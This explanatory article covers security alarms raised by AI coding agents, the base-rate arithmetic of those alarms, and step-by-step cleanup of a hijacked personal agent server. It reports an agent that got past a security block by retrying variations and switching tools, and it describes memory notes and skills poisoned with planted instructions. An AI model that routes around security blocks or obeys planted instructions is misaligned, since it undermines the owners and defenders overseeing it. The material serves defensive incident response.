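Agents write scripts, download programs, open stored logins and work at night. Security software treats these actions as suspicious because, on most computers, only intruders used to do several of them in a row.

Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined a week of alarms in June that coding agents set off on customers' Windows computers. Counted by the number of computers affected, 56.2% of the blocked actions involved access to stored credentials. Many of these came from an add-on that unlocks saved browser data so that the agent can use websites. Another agent tried to download a Python installer from the official site with a Windows tool that intruders also like. When Sophos's software blocked it, the agent tried several variations over ten minutes and then switched to another tool. Sophos notes that this persistence used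 to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script.

Other security companies have seen the same thing. Elastic describes a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that opened a tunnel to the internet and installed a program to run at startup, both of which are common in real intrusions. The Hacker News (2026) notes that harmless agents, agents run by attackers and hijacked agents now all take such actions, so the action alone is weaker evidence of an attack than it once was.

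*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) gives the best figures on how often such alarms matter. Fishbein's employer, the security company Intezer, reviewed about 73,000 alarms related to AI tools in its customers' systems. It classified 94.1% as noise and 5.8% as risky use, such as running an agent with its permission prompts switched off. About 0.02%, or roughly 15, were real attacks. These included phishing emails that used the names of AI companies, but none was a break-in through an organization's own agent.

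These were mostly coding agents on company computers, so the figures are weak evidence of how often personal agents on rented servers are hijacked, but they give a sense of how many false alarms an agent can cause. A security team must first work out whether a person or a program issued a command. This is easier for the owner of one personal agent on a dedicated server, because the agent does almost everything there and the owner can compare its activity with what they asked for.

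### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 1,000 people run agents and that attackers have hijacked 10 of them. An alarm goes off for 9 of those 10. It also goes off for 5% of the other 990, or about 50 healthy agents. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements. The share of alarms that are real is then

9 ÷ (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

The alarm goes off for nine in ten hijacked agents and only one in twenty healthy ones. Five out of six alarms are still false, because healthy agents are far more common than hijacked ones. If attackers had hijacked only one agent in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real.

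*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), which predates AI agents, argues that false alarms limit intrusion detection systems more than missed attacks do. Its example is a small network that produces a million log entries a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. If a detector caught 70% of those 20 entries and wrongly flagged one harmless entry in 100,000, about four in ten of its alarms would be false. Axelsson feared that the person in charge would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

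Likewise, if the alarm caught all 10 hijackings among the 1,000 agents, the share of real alarms would rise only from 15% to 17%. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 27%. An owner therefore gains more by silencing alarms about routine jobs than by adding new alarms.

Requiring two signs helps even more. If a second check had the same error rates and were independent of the first, both would flag about 8 hijacked agents and 2 or 3 healthy ones, so 77% of the double alarms would be real. However, two hijackings would go unnoticed. Real signs are rarely independent. For example, an agent that installs a program on request will produce both a new process and new connections. High processor load at night together with a login key that nobody remembers adding is much harder to explain innocently.

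With these numbers, one alarm on one agent justifies half an hour with the transcripts, but not a rebuild.

### Cleaning up, in order

Once the owner has good reason to think that someone else controls an agent or its server, taking the next steps in the wrong order can destroy evidence or give the intruder the new passwords.

#### Cut the network

Blocking all traffic stops the spam or scanning, prevents further theft and keeps new orders from arriving. It also disables an agent that relies on a model hosted by a provider. The owner should set the block in the hosting company's control panel, which the intruder can't reach. Embrace The Red advises having an off switch ready beforehand, and a rule prepared in that panel would work as one.

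OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* instead begins with stopping the gateway, but that is not enough if the intruder has installed malware. Switching the server off also works, but it erases anything held only in memory. For Akamai's miner, that included the running copy of the program.

#### Keep the evidence

Most hosting companies let a customer copy a server's whole disk from the control panel. Before making the copy, the owner can record the running programs through the host's web console, which usually works without the server's network connection. The cybersecurity agencies of five countries, including the United States and Britain, also put collecting evidence first in *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020).

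An owner who follows OpenClaw's own list replaces the credentials before checking the logs, and could erase the log of the break-in before reading it. According to OpenClaw, some credential changes require a restart, and the version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, from early February 2026, deleted program logs more than 24 hours old every time it started. The session transcripts are safer, because OpenClaw only renames the file when a user deletes one.

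The evidence may show how the intruder got in and which passwords they reached. Without it, as in Darktrace's case, the owner has to assume the worst about both. A copy of the server kept as evidence still contains every stored key, so it needs as much protection as the server did.

#### Revoke the credentials from another device

Copied keys keep working while the server is offline, so the owner should cancel the gateway token, model keys, chat tokens and cloud keys, change the password of every connected account, and sign out all open sessions. Anything that could quickly lose the owner a lot of money, such as a cryptocurrency wallet or a model key without a spending limit, should be secured before the disk is copied as evidence. Copying the disk takes minutes and needs no attention, so the owner can cancel the remaining credentials while it runs.

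The RAGFlow intrusion shows why stolen keys have to be replaced from another device. Anyone who had entered a new model key through the infected program would have sent it straight to the intruder, so new keys should be added only to the new server.

Microsoft warned in its February guidance that an intruder may keep access after a password change through new app permissions on the owner's accounts. The intruder Darktrace described tried to create a new user. Besides changing passwords, the owner therefore has to check each account for unfamiliar apps, users and login keys.

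#### Rebuild the server

Deleting the malware often fails. When stfn killed the suspicious process, it came back. NadMesh installs three ways back in, and the intruder in Microsoft's LiteLLM case left several, so an attacker can return through any one the owner misses.

Saunders only had to delete one container, because the miner was confined to it and the container had no administrator rights and no access to the host's folders. The load fell from above 15 to about 0.5 within minutes, and Hetzner closed its case within an hour of receiving an explanation. An agent whose sandbox is off is not confined this way. Microsoft recommends treating the whole environment as disposable and reinstalling it regularly, even when nothing seems wrong.

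The new server should start from the hosting company's clean system image. An older full-disk backup may already be compromised, since several of these infections lasted for days before anybody noticed. The owner should install updates, close ports and set up SSH keys before starting the agent for the first time, or the same scanner may find the same hole again.

If a thief only used a copied model key, and the logs show no sign that anyone got into the server, cancelling the key may be enough. If the logs are missing, rebuilding the server is safer, and on a small VPS it takes little work.

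#### Restore memory and skills only after review

Microsoft notes that OpenClaw's workspace folder can be backed up separately from the credentials, which makes it the natural thing to restore. But the folder includes the instruction files, memory notes and skills, so restoring it without checking them first could hijack the new server at the first heartbeat.

The agent's memory is the hardest part to judge because, as MITRE found, OpenClaw stored text from web pages, the owner's requests and the output of skills in the same way, without recording where each came from or when it should expire. The owner has to read the notes as plain text on another computer, without giving them to an agent, and keep only the facts they recognize. They should delete any line that instructs the agent to do something or sends it to a web address for rules. The search index that OpenClaw builds from its notes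 should not be carried over either, because it may still contain passages deleted from the files.

The owner should get skills from their original source, read them again, and set up scheduled jobs again by hand. Connecting the accounts one at a time over the following days makes it easier to tell which one is involved if the agent acts strangely again.
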